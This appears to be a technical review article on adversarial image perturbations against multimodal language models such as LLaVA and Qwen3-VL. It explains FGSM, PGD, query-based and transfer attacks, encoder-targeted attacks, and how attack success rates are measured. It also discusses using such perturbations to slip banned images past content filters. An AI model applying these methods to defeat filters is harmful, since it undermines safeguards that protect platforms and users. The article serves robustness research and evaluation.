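# Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Language Models Used as Image Classifiers

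## Image classifiers, multimodal language models and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial attack on an image model is a deliberate change to a picture, usually too small for a person to notice or care about, that makes the model answer wrongly. Researchers have studied such attacks since 2013, at first on image classifiers, which are neural networks that sort pictures into categories such as "goldfish" or "suspension bridge". People now also classify images with multimodal language models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5, which take both images and text as input and answer in text. Anyone who shows one of these models a photo and asks whether it contains a dog is using it as an image classifier, and an attacker can try to change the answer by altering the photo's pixels.

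A yes-or-no judgement about an image can have serious consequences. Websites run filters that check whether an upload is pornographic, and *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives Clarifai's commercial filter as an example of a system that an attacker might target. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) mentions medical diagnosis and the identification of dangerous species among the uses of multimodal language models. If someone asks whether a mushroom is poisonous, wrongly answering "no" is far worse than wrongly answering "yes".

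### How a conventional classifier answers

A conventional classifier works from a fixed list of labels, which its makers settle before they train it. The usual list comes from ImageNet-1k, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories. The network receives a picture as a grid of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. It puts these through many layers of arithmetic and ends with one score $z_i$ for each label. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1,

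$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the program returns the label with the highest probability.

The probability of "cat" can therefore rise only if the probability of other labels falls. The classifier also always picks a label, even when none fits. ImageNet has no label for a seagull, so a conventional classifier has to give a photo of one some other label. Kisel and colleagues had people relabel 31,250 ImageNet photos and found that 4.3% showed nothing on the list of labels.

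CLIP, a public model from 2021, lets the user choose the list of labels. It consists of two networks, one for images and one for texts, and both output vectors in the same space. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how CLIP was trained to predict which image goes with which text. To classify a photo, the user writes each candidate label as a short text, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the text whose vector points most nearly in the same direction as the image's vector (the highest cosine similarity). This is called zero-shot classification because the user can switch to a new list of labels without further training. The result is still always one of the listed labels, even if none of them fits the photo.

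### How a multimodal language model answers

LLaVA, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built from existing parts, shows the design at its simplest. A vision encoder, in this case the image half of CLIP, turns the picture $X_v$ into a grid of feature vectors, $Z_v = g(X_v)$. A trained matrix $W$ then converts each of these into a vector of the same size as those that the language model uses for words: $H_v = W \cdot Z_v$. The language model receives the picture's vectors and the question's vectors in one sequence. From there on it does what any language model does. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, one token is chosen, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole answer $X_a$ to a question $X_q$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

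$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_q) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid X_v, X_q, x_{<i}).$$

Newer models have kept this design. Qwen3-VL, an open model described in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), also has a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. It adds connections that carry features from three depths of the encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model.

A model's answer to a yes-or-no question depends almost entirely on the first token. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) put 9,000 such questions to LLaVA-1.5, the successor of LLaVA, and the first token was always either "Yes" (3,893 times) or "No" (5,107 times). The answer therefore depends on which of two tokens has the higher score, and an attacker only has to reverse their order. Reading those scores takes some care, because the vocabulary contains several versions of each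 word. On one set of 3,000 questions, Jayakumar and Thilak compared the scores of lower-case "yes" and "no", which the model never output, and "yes" scored higher for 56% of the questions that the model had answered "No".

### Three ways of asking

The simplest way to use a multimodal language model as a classifier is to ask about one label at a time. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) turned this method into a standard test, POPE, with questions like "Is there a chair in the image?" Because each question covers only one label, a model can answer "yes" to both "dog" and "cat" for the same photo, and it can't use a yes-or-no answer to report that the animal is actually a fox.

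Models get a fair number of these questions wrong with no attacker involved. POPE's hardest set asks about objects that tend to go with what the picture shows, like a refrigerator in a kitchen. On that set, the counts of Jayakumar and Thilak have LLaVA-1.5 answering "No" about 326 of 1,500 objects that were there and "Yes" about 182 of 1,500 that weren't. (POPE calls this set "adversarial", which is confusing, since nobody has touched the pixels.)

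Another option is to give the model a list of labels and have it choose. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) did this with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. The prompt began "You are an ImageNet classifier", listed all 1,000 labels, and told the model to choose exactly one, guessing if uncertain. This is about as close as a language model gets to a conventional classifier, and it removes the answer "none of these". Models sometimes answer outside the list anyway. Kisel and colleagues found that GPT-4o did so for 5.3% of images, and the open model LLaVA-OneVision for 26.8%.

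The model's answer depends heavily on which other labels are on the list. In the same study, on a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o picked the original ImageNet label 99.6% of the time when the three alternatives were random, 90.7% when they were labels that a strong conventional classifier tends to confuse with the right one, and 74.7% when it was given the full list of 1,000 labels. An attacker should therefore find it easier to change the answer to a similar label than to an unrelated one, and can't get a label that isn't on the list unless the model breaks its instructions.

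The last way is open naming, which means asking the model a question such as "What is in this photo?" without listing the possible labels. The model can answer "dog", "golden retriever" or "a pet asleep on a sofa", and the evaluator must then decide which label, if any, the answer matches. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, counted an answer as right if it contained the name of the true label. By that rule, LLaVA-1.5 scored 22.8% on ImageNet. Its vision encoder scored 74.8% when used alone as a CLIP classifier that chose from the list of labels.

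Those are different tasks, so the gap overstates the problem. However, when Zhang and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the activations in LLaVA-1.5's last layer, it scored 77.1%. The information needed to identify the object reaches the last layer, but the model fails to turn it into the right word. A perturbation may therefore change the encoder's output without changing the model's answer.

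### Perturbations and their budget

An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is a set of small changes, one for each number in the image, computed to make a model answer wrongly. The attacker adds it to the clean image $x$ to get the attacked image $x + \delta$. To keep the change small, the attacker accepts a perturbation budget ε, the most that any single pixel value may move:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

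Papers usually write ε as a fraction of 255. At ε = 16/255, a pixel value of 120 may change to anything from 104 to 136. A value of 5 may only change to something from 0 to 21, because pixel values can't be negative. This limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker may change all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 RGB image.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred attacks, describes a perturbation size of 16/255 as common practice. This is about 6% of the full pixel range, and the pattern can show on a clear sky or a bare wall, so papers that call perturbations of this size imperceptible slightly overstate how well they are hidden.

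The attacker finds the perturbation with the gradient, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small nudge makes the model's answer worse. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, takes one full step in that direction:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\right),$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output, $y$ is the true label and $L$ measures how wrong the output is. Several small steps work much better, because the attacker can recompute the gradient after each one. In the tests of Wang and colleagues, one step made ResNet-50, a widely used conventional classifier, mislabel 49.2% of images. Ten steps of 1.6/255 each, within the same total budget, brought that to 99.6%. The recipe carries over to a multimodal language model, where the gradient can run from the probability of the word "yes" back to the pixels.

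An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong label, called the target label. Ilyas and colleagues point out that targeted attacks are strictly harder. With 1,000 possible labels, 999 count as success for an untargeted attack, but only one does for a targeted attack. Wang and colleagues allow 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

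This distinction is less clear for yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer. But changing a correct "yes" to "no" is still a different task from changing a correct "no" to "yes". If the photo contains a dog, it may be enough to disrupt whatever the model relied on to recognize it. If there is no dog, the perturbation has to add something that the model mistakes for one.

Research on adversarial perturbations predates multimodal language models. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, trace it to papers by Szegedy and colleagues in 2013 and Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014. Goodfellow's group, and Papernot's in 2016, also reported that an adversarial image computed against one network often works on another. In 2018 Ilyas and colleagues carried out a targeted attack on Google's commercial image-labelling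 service without access to its internals. CLIP followed in 2021, and by 2023 LLaVA had connected CLIP's image encoder to a language model, which carried the vulnerability over to multimodal models. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, tabulate 65 studies of attacks and vulnerabilities, 58 of which involve images or video.

### What the attacker can see

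In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute the gradient exactly. This is possible with LLaVA or Qwen3-VL, whose weights anyone can download. The weights of GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude are not public, so an outsider has to find a useful perturbation another way.

One way is to ask the model many times. In a query-based attack, the attacker adds random noise to the image, sends it in, watches how the score of the target label moves, and averages over many such trials to estimate the gradient:

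$$\nabla F(x) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i\, F(x + \sigma\delta_i).$$

Here $F$ is the score, each $\delta_i$ is a random pattern and $\sigma$ sets its strength. Ilyas and colleagues tested this attack on a conventional ImageNet classifier at ε = 0.05, or about 13/255. With access to the classifier's probabilities, the targeted attack succeeded on 99.2% of images and took a median of 11,550 queries. When the classifier returned only its top label, the success rate fell to 90% and the median rose to 2.7 million queries.

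Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries at the time. At that price, attacking a single image costs about $28 with 11,550 queries and about $6,500 with 2.7 million. An attacker faces the more expensive case when a chat model replies only "yes" or "no", unless the provider also returns token probabilities. These figures are from 2018 and for a different kind of model, so only their order of magnitude is useful here, but they still explain why someone who wants to test hundreds of images on a closed model would look for a cheaper method.

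In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, an open model whose gradients are available, and then sends the finished image to the closed model. This requires only one query per image, and the attacker can send the same image to any other closed model.

Transfer attacks succeed less often than attacks computed on the target model itself. Wang and colleagues computed untargeted perturbations on ResNet-50 with a popular ten-step method. These changed the answer on 99.9% of images for ResNet-50 itself, 57.9% for VGG-16, a network of broadly similar design, and 14.5% for ViT, which has a quite different architecture. GRA, one of the stronger methods in the comparison, raised the figure for ViT to 46.3%. A failed transfer attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust, because the surrogate may have been a poor match for it.

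Attackers use CLIP and similar encoders because many multimodal language models are built on them. Zhang and colleagues note that the LLaVA series uses CLIP's encoder and the BLIP series a similar one called EVA. Qwen3-VL uses SigLIP 2, a later model trained, like CLIP, on images with matching texts. SigLIP 2 also takes the top nine places in a ranking of encoders for multimodal language models in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), so it is likely to stay popular for now. Jain and colleagues argue that a model built on an existing encoder inherits that encoder's adversarial weaknesses. CLIP is also convenient because it compares images with texts, so an attacker can type any target label, such as "a photo of a dog", and push the image's vector towards the label's.

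How well CLIP works as a surrogate depends on what the developers did with the encoder afterwards. Liu and colleagues kept CLIP's weights frozen while they trained LLaVA, so an attacker who uses the same CLIP model has an exact copy of LLaVA's vision encoder. The Qwen team kept training SigLIP 2 together with the rest of the model, so the public version is related but not identical to the encoder inside Qwen3-VL. The companies behind GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude have published little about their encoders, so using CLIP as a surrogate for them is an educated guess. Attackers often compute one perturbation against several surrogates at once, hoping that if it misleads all of them, it will mislead the closed model too.

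## What counts as a successful attack on a yes-or-no answer

Suppose an attacker perturbs a photo of a dog to pass it off as a cat. The true label is "dog" and the target label is "cat". A tester shows the attacked image to a multimodal language model in two separate conversations, asking "Is there a dog in this image?" in one and "Is there a cat in this image?" in the other. There are four possible pairs of answers. In the table below, the model "accepts" a label if it answers "yes" to the question about it, and "rejects" it if it answers "no".

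| Dog? | Cat? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | True label kept, target rejected |
| yes | yes | Both accepted |
| no | no | Both rejected |
| no | yes | True label replaced by the target |

What counts as a success depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter only needs a "no" to the true label, so the last two rows both count. Someone who wants the filter to block a harmless picture needs a "yes" to the target label, whether or not the model still recognizes the dog. Only the last row is a complete misclassification, with the model answering "no" to dog and "yes" to cat.

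A conventional classifier returns a single top label. It can reject both "cat" and "dog" by returning "fox", but it can't accept both, so every successful targeted attack replaces the original label with the target. The same is true of a multimodal language model that has to choose exactly one label from a list. But when a tester asks about each label separately, a "yes" for "cat" doesn't determine the answer for "dog".

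A test that asks only about the target therefore can't show whether the attack replaced the true label or added the target alongside it. *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* (2024) is mostly about conventional classifiers, but it includes a small test of this kind on four multimodal language models. The question was "Is this image a photo of {target label}? Yes or No?", and a "yes" counted as a success. That wording may lead a model to answer based on the photo's main subject, which would make it less likely to accept two labels at once, but checking this would require a second question about the true label.

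### Calculating the success rate

The simplest success rate is the share of attacked images on which the model accepts the target. This overstates the attack's effect if the model already accepted the target on some of the unaltered images. A fairer rate counts only images on which the model answered correctly before the attack.

For image $i$, let $t_i$ be the answer to the target question on the clean version and $t_i'$ the answer on the attacked version, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Let $y_i$ and $y_i'$ be the same for the question about the true label. There are then at least three sensible success rates:

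$$R_{\text{target accepted}} = \frac{\sum_i (1-t_i)\,t_i'}{\sum_i (1-t_i)}, \qquad R_{\text{true label lost}} = \frac{\sum_i y_i\,(1-y_i')}{\sum_i y_i},$$

$$R_{\text{replaced}} = \frac{\sum_i y_i(1-t_i)\,(1-y_i')\,t_i'}{\sum_i y_i(1-t_i)}.$$

In each case, the denominator is the number of clean images the model got right, and the numerator is the number of those for which the attack changed the answer in the required way.

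These can differ greatly. In an invented example, a tester has 100 photos of dogs and asks both questions about the clean and attacked versions of each.

| Dog? | Cat? | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 80 | 40 |
| yes | yes | 10 | 34 |
| no | no | 10 | 14 |
| no | yes | 0 | 12 |

If the 20 photos with a wrong clean answer keep their answers, all the changes come from the 80 photos that the model got right. Of these, 40 are unaffected. In another 24 the model detects a cat as well as the dog, in 4 it no longer detects the dog, and in 12 it detects a cat instead of the dog.

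- The model newly accepts the cat on 36 of the 90 photos where it had rejected it, a success rate of 40%.
- It newly rejects the dog on 16 of the 90 photos where it had accepted it, a success rate of 18%.
- It replaces the dog with the cat on 12 of the 80 photos where both clean answers were right, a success rate of 15%.

Any of these could reasonably count as a paper's attack success rate. A tester who asked only about the cat and only on the attacked images would report 46%.

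Besides the average for each question, readers need to know which answers belong to the same photo. In this example, the model rejects the dog on 26 attacked photos and accepts the cat on 46. From those totals alone, the number of photos on which it replaced the dog with the cat could be anywhere from 0 to 26.

The averages are enough for a rough clean-image correction, though. If $r_{\text{clean}}$ and $r_{\text{adv}}$ are the shares of clean and attacked images on which the model accepts the target, the corrected rate is

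$$\frac{r_{\text{adv}} - r_{\text{clean}}}{1 - r_{\text{clean}}} = \frac{0.46 - 0.10}{1 - 0.10} = 0.40.$$

This matches the first of the three rates because no photo in the example goes from "yes" to "no" on the cat question. If some did, they would cancel out some of the attacker's successes.

When a study reports a fall in accuracy as its success rate, an image that the attack happens to correct likewise cancels out one that it breaks. *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this for untargeted attacks on a related task, locating a named object in an image. For targeted attacks on the same task, the paper uses "attack success rate" differently, counting a success when the model's box sufficiently overlaps a box that the attacker chose.

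### POPE and the yes-rate

How much the clean-image correction matters depends on how often the model says yes to objects that aren't in the image. The POPE benchmark measures this using 500 photos from MSCOCO, a large collection with labelled objects. Each photo has six questions, three about objects in the photo and three about absent ones. The benchmark's three versions choose the absent objects at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or, in the hardest version, from objects that often appear alongside those in the photo.

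Half of the correct answers are "yes", so a perfect model has a yes-rate (the share of questions it answers with "yes") of 50%. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* tested five early models, and three of them had yes-rates far from 50%. LLaVA's was between 95% and 99%, and MultiModal-GPT's was 100% on two of the three versions of the test. If a tester asked only about the target, an attack on such a model would appear to succeed almost every time, even with no perturbation.

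POPE's main score, F1, makes this problem hard to see. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that the model accepts). A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 66.7%. That score suggests a mediocre model, even though its answers give no information about the image. A model that answers "yes" to nearly everything will also get a stable score with almost any wording. This could explain why LLaVA's F1 scores stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% across four wordings, which the paper presents as evidence that POPE is stable.

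LLaVA-1.5 does much better, with yes-rates between 41% and 45% in Jayakumar and Thilak's tests. It answered yes for 43 of 1,500 absent objects (3%) in the random version, 112 (7%) in the version with common objects, and 12% in the hardest version. So the correction is small when the target is unrelated to the photo and considerable when it would fit the scene.

The image set used in *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* comes with a fixed target label for each picture, and a model might accept some of these labels without any attack. The target label for a photo of a soccer ball is "potter's wheel", which a model is unlikely to accept for the clean photo. But the target label for a photo of a viaduct is "bullet train", and the viaduct may well have a train on it. The paper gives no clean-image baseline for its multimodal models, so its success rates could include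 some cases where the model would have said yes to the clean photo.

### Reading the answer from token scores

To calculate any of these rates, the tester must know whether the model answered "yes". With an open model, a tester can read this from the token scores without generating a full reply. The October 2026 audit by Jayakumar and Thilak shows how this method can go wrong.

LLaVA-1.5's vocabulary has four versions each of "yes" and "no": with or without a capital letter, and with or without a space in front. The model always used the capitalized version with a space, but Jayakumar and Thilak had come across a rule in evaluation code that compared the lower-case versions without a space. They recommend comparing the best-scoring version of each word instead:

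$$\text{answer "yes" if} \quad \max_{k \in S_{\text{yes}}} \ell_k > \max_{k \in S_{\text{no}}} \ell_k,$$

where $\ell_k$ is the score of token $k$, and $S_{\text{yes}}$ and $S_{\text{no}}$ are the sets of versions of each word. On POPE's hardest version, this rule gave a yes-rate of 45.2% and an F1 of 82.2%. The lower-case rule gave a yes-rate of 76.0% and an F1 of 76.1%, for exactly the same answers by the model.

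The lower-case rule would distort an attack test far more than the six-point drop in F1 suggests. It makes LLaVA-1.5 appear to accept 842 of the 1,500 absent objects, when the model actually accepts 182. A tester who used this rule and asked only about the target would measure a 56% success rate on untouched photos. An attacker could make the same mistake while computing the perturbation. Pushing lower-case "yes" above lower-case "no" doesn't change the answer if the model still outputs a capitalized "No". On 924 of the 3,000 questions in POPE's hardest version, the model output "No" even though lower-case "yes" ranked above lower-case "no".

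Tokens also have different numbers in different models. When Jayakumar and Thilak used LLaVA-1.5's eight token numbers on Qwen2-VL and on a version of LLaVA built on a different language model, F1 dropped to zero. When they looked up the right tokens in each model's own vocabulary, F1 was between 0.80 and 0.92 on all five models they tested.

Searching the generated text for "yes" or "no" avoids the token problem and gave identical results for most of the models. It failed for InstructBLIP because the decoded text didn't begin with the answer. The search matched a word in the wrong place, so InstructBLIP scored 66.7%, the same as a model that always answers "yes".

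The audit included no attacks, and it ran LLaVA-1.5 in a compressed 4-bit form, so the size of the effect may be different in other settings. Jayakumar and Thilak couldn't confirm that any published result relied on the faulty rule, because none of the six papers they surveyed states its rule for reading the answers.

### Refusals, hedged answers and random variation

A closed chat model may return only text, which may contain neither "yes" nor "no". *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* therefore sorts replies into four groups (refused, uncertain, failed and succeeded) and divides the number of successes by the total of 100 images. Llama 3.2, for example, refused to answer 10 times and gave 5 uncertain answers. The attack succeeded on 43 images, which is 43% of the total but 51% of the 85 images that received a clear answer.

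Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, instead calculate the success rate over valid, non-empty responses. They also count the opposite answer as a success. The model judges whether a text matches the image, and the attack succeeds if the model says they don't match. Without a check on clean images, a model that rejected everything would give an attack success rate of 0% on the first test and 100% on the second.

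If the attacker wants a "yes" to the question about the target label, a refusal is a failure. A refusal is harder to classify on the question about the true label, because the model no longer confirms that there is a dog but doesn't deny it either. It's safest to report refusals separately from yes and no answers, for both clean and attacked images. If a model refuses just as often on the clean images, the perturbation probably isn't the reason.

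Answers can also change by chance. Chat models often pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same image can get a "yes" on one attempt and a "no" on the next. Jayakumar and Thilak reran 3,000 questions with this randomness switched off and got the same answer on 2,998. Testers of closed models may not have that control. Ren and colleagues note that the closed services in their study offered no seed, the setting that would make the random choices repeatable.

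Random variation in a model's answers can easily look like a successful attack. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Is this a cat?" 10% of the time for any dog photo, attacked or not. A tester asks once about each clean photo, keeps the photos that got a "no", and then asks once about the attacked versions. About 10% of these answers will flip to "yes", even though the perturbation did nothing. Restricting the test to photos the model first answered correctly doesn't prevent this, but the correction based on averages gives a result of about zero. Testers can also ask about the clean photos twice and count how many answers change without an attack.

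Success rates measured on few images are imprecise. A success rate of 40% on 90 photos has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 50%, so a gap of a few points between two attacks tested on 100 photos each is weak evidence that one is better.

### Scoring open descriptions

In some tests, the tester asks for a description of the attacked image instead of asking about a label, and then has to decide whether the target is in the description. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, score this in two ways. In both, the target is a second photo instead of a label, because their attack pushes the features of one photo towards those of another.

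The first measure is the keyword matching rate. People write down several keywords for each target photo, such as "kid, eating, cake". GPT-4o then looks for each keyword, or a phrase with a similar meaning, in the description of the attacked image. Li and colleagues checked 20% of its decisions by hand. They report separate success rates for matching at least a quarter, at least half, and all of the keywords.

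The second measure is model-graded success. The model under attack describes both the attacked image and the target photo, and a language model rates how similar the two descriptions are, from 0 to 1. A score above 0.3 counts as a success.

These criteria give very different success rates. For one attack on GPT-4o with 100 images, the rate was 95% by similarity grade and 82%, 54% or 13% by keywords, depending on the keyword threshold.

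A similarity threshold of 0.3 is generous, because the grading instructions describe scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar" and reserve higher scores for descriptions with the same subject. When Li and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o test on 1,000 images, the success rate was 86.8% at a threshold of 0.3, 61.4% at 0.5 and 5.6% at 0.9. The success rate of an older attack, AnyAttack, fell from 41.9% at 0.3 to 8.2% at 0.5. The newer attack was therefore about twice as successful as AnyAttack at 0.3 and more than seven times as successful at 0.5.

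Later papers have kept the method but changed the details. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.5 but also reports results at 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, so readers can at least compare them with other studies. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) uses the same criteria for similarity but restricts each description to one sentence of at most 20 words, which probably limits how much the two descriptions can differ.

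The grading instructions also don't clearly distinguish addition from replacement. They tell the grader to keep the score high if one description contains extra information that doesn't contradict the other. If the target photo shows a cat, "a dog next to a cat" should get a good score, even though the model has correctly recognized the dog.

Keyword matching needs a clean-image baseline as much as yes-or-no questions do. Li and colleagues also tested AttackVLM, an early attack, on GPT-4o with budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. By the most lenient keyword threshold, its success rate was 8% at all three budgets. A real effect should grow with the budget, so most of these matches are probably coincidences. A keyword like "eating" may fit both the clean photo and the target.

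Li and colleagues found that when three older attacks failed, 6% to 21% of GPT-4o's descriptions and 45% to 76% of Gemini 2.0's were vague, with words like "blurry" or "abstract". Many of these images might have ended up in the "both rejected" row if a tester had asked the two yes-or-no questions about them, whereas keyword and similarity scoring just count them as failures.

Other studies compare the description of the attacked image with that of the clean image, which again measures something different. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) tried to make four open models output chosen phrases. The response changed in 66.4% of 6,615 cases, but anything related to the attacker's phrase appeared in only 0.756%. They used a language model to check whether the phrase had appeared, and they report that repeating the check reproduces its results only to within about 5%.

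None of these rates can be compared with a yes-or-no rate, because a yes-or-no question names the target and the model only has to agree, while an open question requires the model to name the target itself. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* reports that InstructBLIP answered "yes" about all 664 objects it had mentioned in its captions, and MiniGPT-4 did so for 961 of 1,034. But a model can also say "yes" to an object it would never have mentioned. It should therefore be easier for an attack to get a "yes" to "cat" than to get a cat into the description.

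Conversely, a lenient similarity grade can count an attack as successful when it would fail on a yes-or-no question. If the target photo shows a cat and the model describes the attacked image as "a lion resting in the grass", the grader may well give the description more than 0.3 for the shared theme. But the same model might answer "no" when asked whether there is a cat in the image.

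## Experiments with full access to an open model

A white-box attack searches for the most damaging perturbation within the budget, so it shows how fragile an open model is in the worst case.

### How tiny changes add up

For an image $x$ and a question $q$, the margin is the score of "yes" minus the score of "no":

$$m(x,q) = \ell_{\text{yes}}(x,q) - \ell_{\text{no}}(x,q).$$

The model answers "yes" if the margin is positive and "no" if it is negative. Because of the softmax function, the margin equals the log of the ratio of the two probabilities, so at a margin of −5, "no" is about 148 times as likely as "yes". If the vocabulary has several versions of each word, the margin can cover them all. *FLIP* (2026), a paper on adjusting a model's internal activations, does this by taking, for each word, the log of the summed exponentials of its versions' scores.

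Suppose the photo shows a dog, the question is "Is there a cat in this image?", and the margin is −5. The attacker needs to raise it by 5. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of the margin with respect to pixel value $j$, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. For small changes $\delta_j$,

$$m(x+\delta,q) \approx m(x,q) + \sum_j g_j\,\delta_j.$$

The attacker can choose each $\delta_j$ separately, anywhere between −ε and ε. The best choice is always to use the whole budget in the direction of the gradient, $\delta_j = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_j)$, which adds $\epsilon|g_j|$ to the margin. The largest possible shift is therefore about

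$$\epsilon \sum_j |g_j|.$$

This is the fast gradient sign method again, with the margin as the quantity to change.

A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 values. To shift the margin by 5 at ε = 4/255, their absolute gradients must add up to about 319, an average of 0.00094 per value. In this made-up example, changing a single value with that gradient from 0 to 255 would move the margin by less than 0.001, so the combined shift can reach 5 even though each value has very little influence.

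Random noise of the same strength would have almost no effect. If every gradient had this average size and each value moved up or down at random, most of the contributions would cancel out, and the typical shift would be about 0.009 instead of 5. This is why a model can classify a grainy photo correctly and still misclassify an attacked photo that looks clean.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this "linear explanation" for conventional classifiers. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) reproduces their best-known example, in which a perturbation with ε = 0.007 (less than 2/255) changed a classifier's answer from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3%.

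Replacing the dog with a cat is harder than adding a cat, because the same perturbation has to raise the cat margin and lower the dog margin. Some pixel changes will do both, but others will help with one and hurt the other, so a budget large enough to get a "yes" for the cat may be too small to also get a "no" for the dog.

### Projected gradient descent

The linear estimate is reliable only close to the clean image. The gradients change as the pixels change, so the best initial direction may soon stop helping, and the true shift can be smaller or larger than estimated. Saving the altered image in an ordinary file format rounds every pixel value to a whole number, which can undo some of the finer changes. The margin applies only to the first token, so it may not determine the answer if the model writes out its reasoning first.

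Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with the changing gradients by taking many small steps. To push the answer towards "yes", the attacker repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x m(x^t,q)\right)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. At every step, the attacker computes the gradient for the current image, moves each pixel value by $\alpha$, and then applies the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$. The projection just puts any value that has strayed too far back to the nearest allowed one. With ε = 4/255 and $\alpha$ = 1/255, a value of 120 can climb to 124 in four steps and then has to stop there. If its gradient later changes sign, it comes back down.

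To push the answer towards "no", the attacker subtracts the step instead of adding it. PGD often begins at a random point within the budget, and attackers may try several starting points. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass, so running many steps takes a lot of compute for a model with billions of weights.

If PGD finds an image that changes the answer, the model is vulnerable at the budget tested, but when PGD fails, more steps or a different step size might still have worked. A reported success rate is therefore a lower bound on what the best possible attack could achieve.

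Researchers still use PGD in much this form. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test that updates the image, within a budget of 4/255, to raise the score of one chosen wrong answer token until the model answers incorrectly. PGD can also change a model's confidence without changing its answer. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) does this with four open models, lowering a confidence score when the answer is right and raising it when the answer is wrong. The attack accepts only images on which every answer token still leads its closest competitor by at least 1.0. This matters to anyone who plans to catch wrong answers by discarding those with low confidence.

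An attacker with full access to a model can do more than reverse a yes-or-no answer. According to Fox and colleagues, Bailey and colleagues used PGD in 2023 to make a version of LLaVA produce outputs they chose, including exact strings of text. They tested budgets from 1/255 to 64/255 and reported success rates above 80% for four kinds of attack. In the same year, Schlarmann and Hein manipulated the captions generated by OpenFlamingo, another open model, with a budget of just 1/255.

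### Why attacking the vision encoder can be enough

Computing gradients through the whole language model takes a lot of computation and may be unnecessary. The language model receives the image only as vectors produced by the vision encoder. If an attacked dog photo produced exactly the same vectors as a cat photo, the model would have to treat it as the cat photo, whatever the question. An attacker can therefore target the encoder alone, changing the image so that its vectors move away from their original values or towards those of another picture.

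One possible objection is that the layer between the encoder and the language model might filter out the change. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, show that this can't happen when the connection is a single matrix $W$ whose smallest singular value is above zero. If the attack changes the encoder's output by $\Delta Z_v$, the language model's input changes by at least

$$\|W\,\Delta Z_v\|_F \ge \sigma_{\min}(W)\,\|\Delta Z_v\|_F.$$

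Here, $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the overall size of a set of vectors (the square root of the sum of all squared entries), and $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest factor by which $W$ can scale a vector. Mei and colleagues measured $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ at about 0.597 for LLaVA-1.5, so the change keeps at least about 60% of its size after $W$ is applied. This guarantees that the language model receives different input, but its answer may not change.

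The effect of an attack also depends on which of the encoder's vectors the attacker changes. CLIP divides a picture into patches and outputs one vector for each, plus a summary vector for the whole image. CLIP compares the summary vector with texts, but LLaVA uses the patch vectors. Mei and colleagues attacked each kind in LLaVA-1.5 with 100 steps of PGD at ε = 4/255. The F1 score on POPE, a yes-or-no test about objects in photos, fell from 84.5% to 59.1% with attacks on the summary vector and to 42.8% with attacks on the patch vectors.

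Mei and colleagues take the low F1 score, 42.8%, as a sign that the attack could increase hallucination. But if half of the questions were about objects in the photo, and the model did no worse than chance, that score means it answered yes for only 27% to 37% of those objects. The attack seems mostly to have made the model miss objects, which is little evidence of whether the attacker could have made it report a cat that wasn't there.

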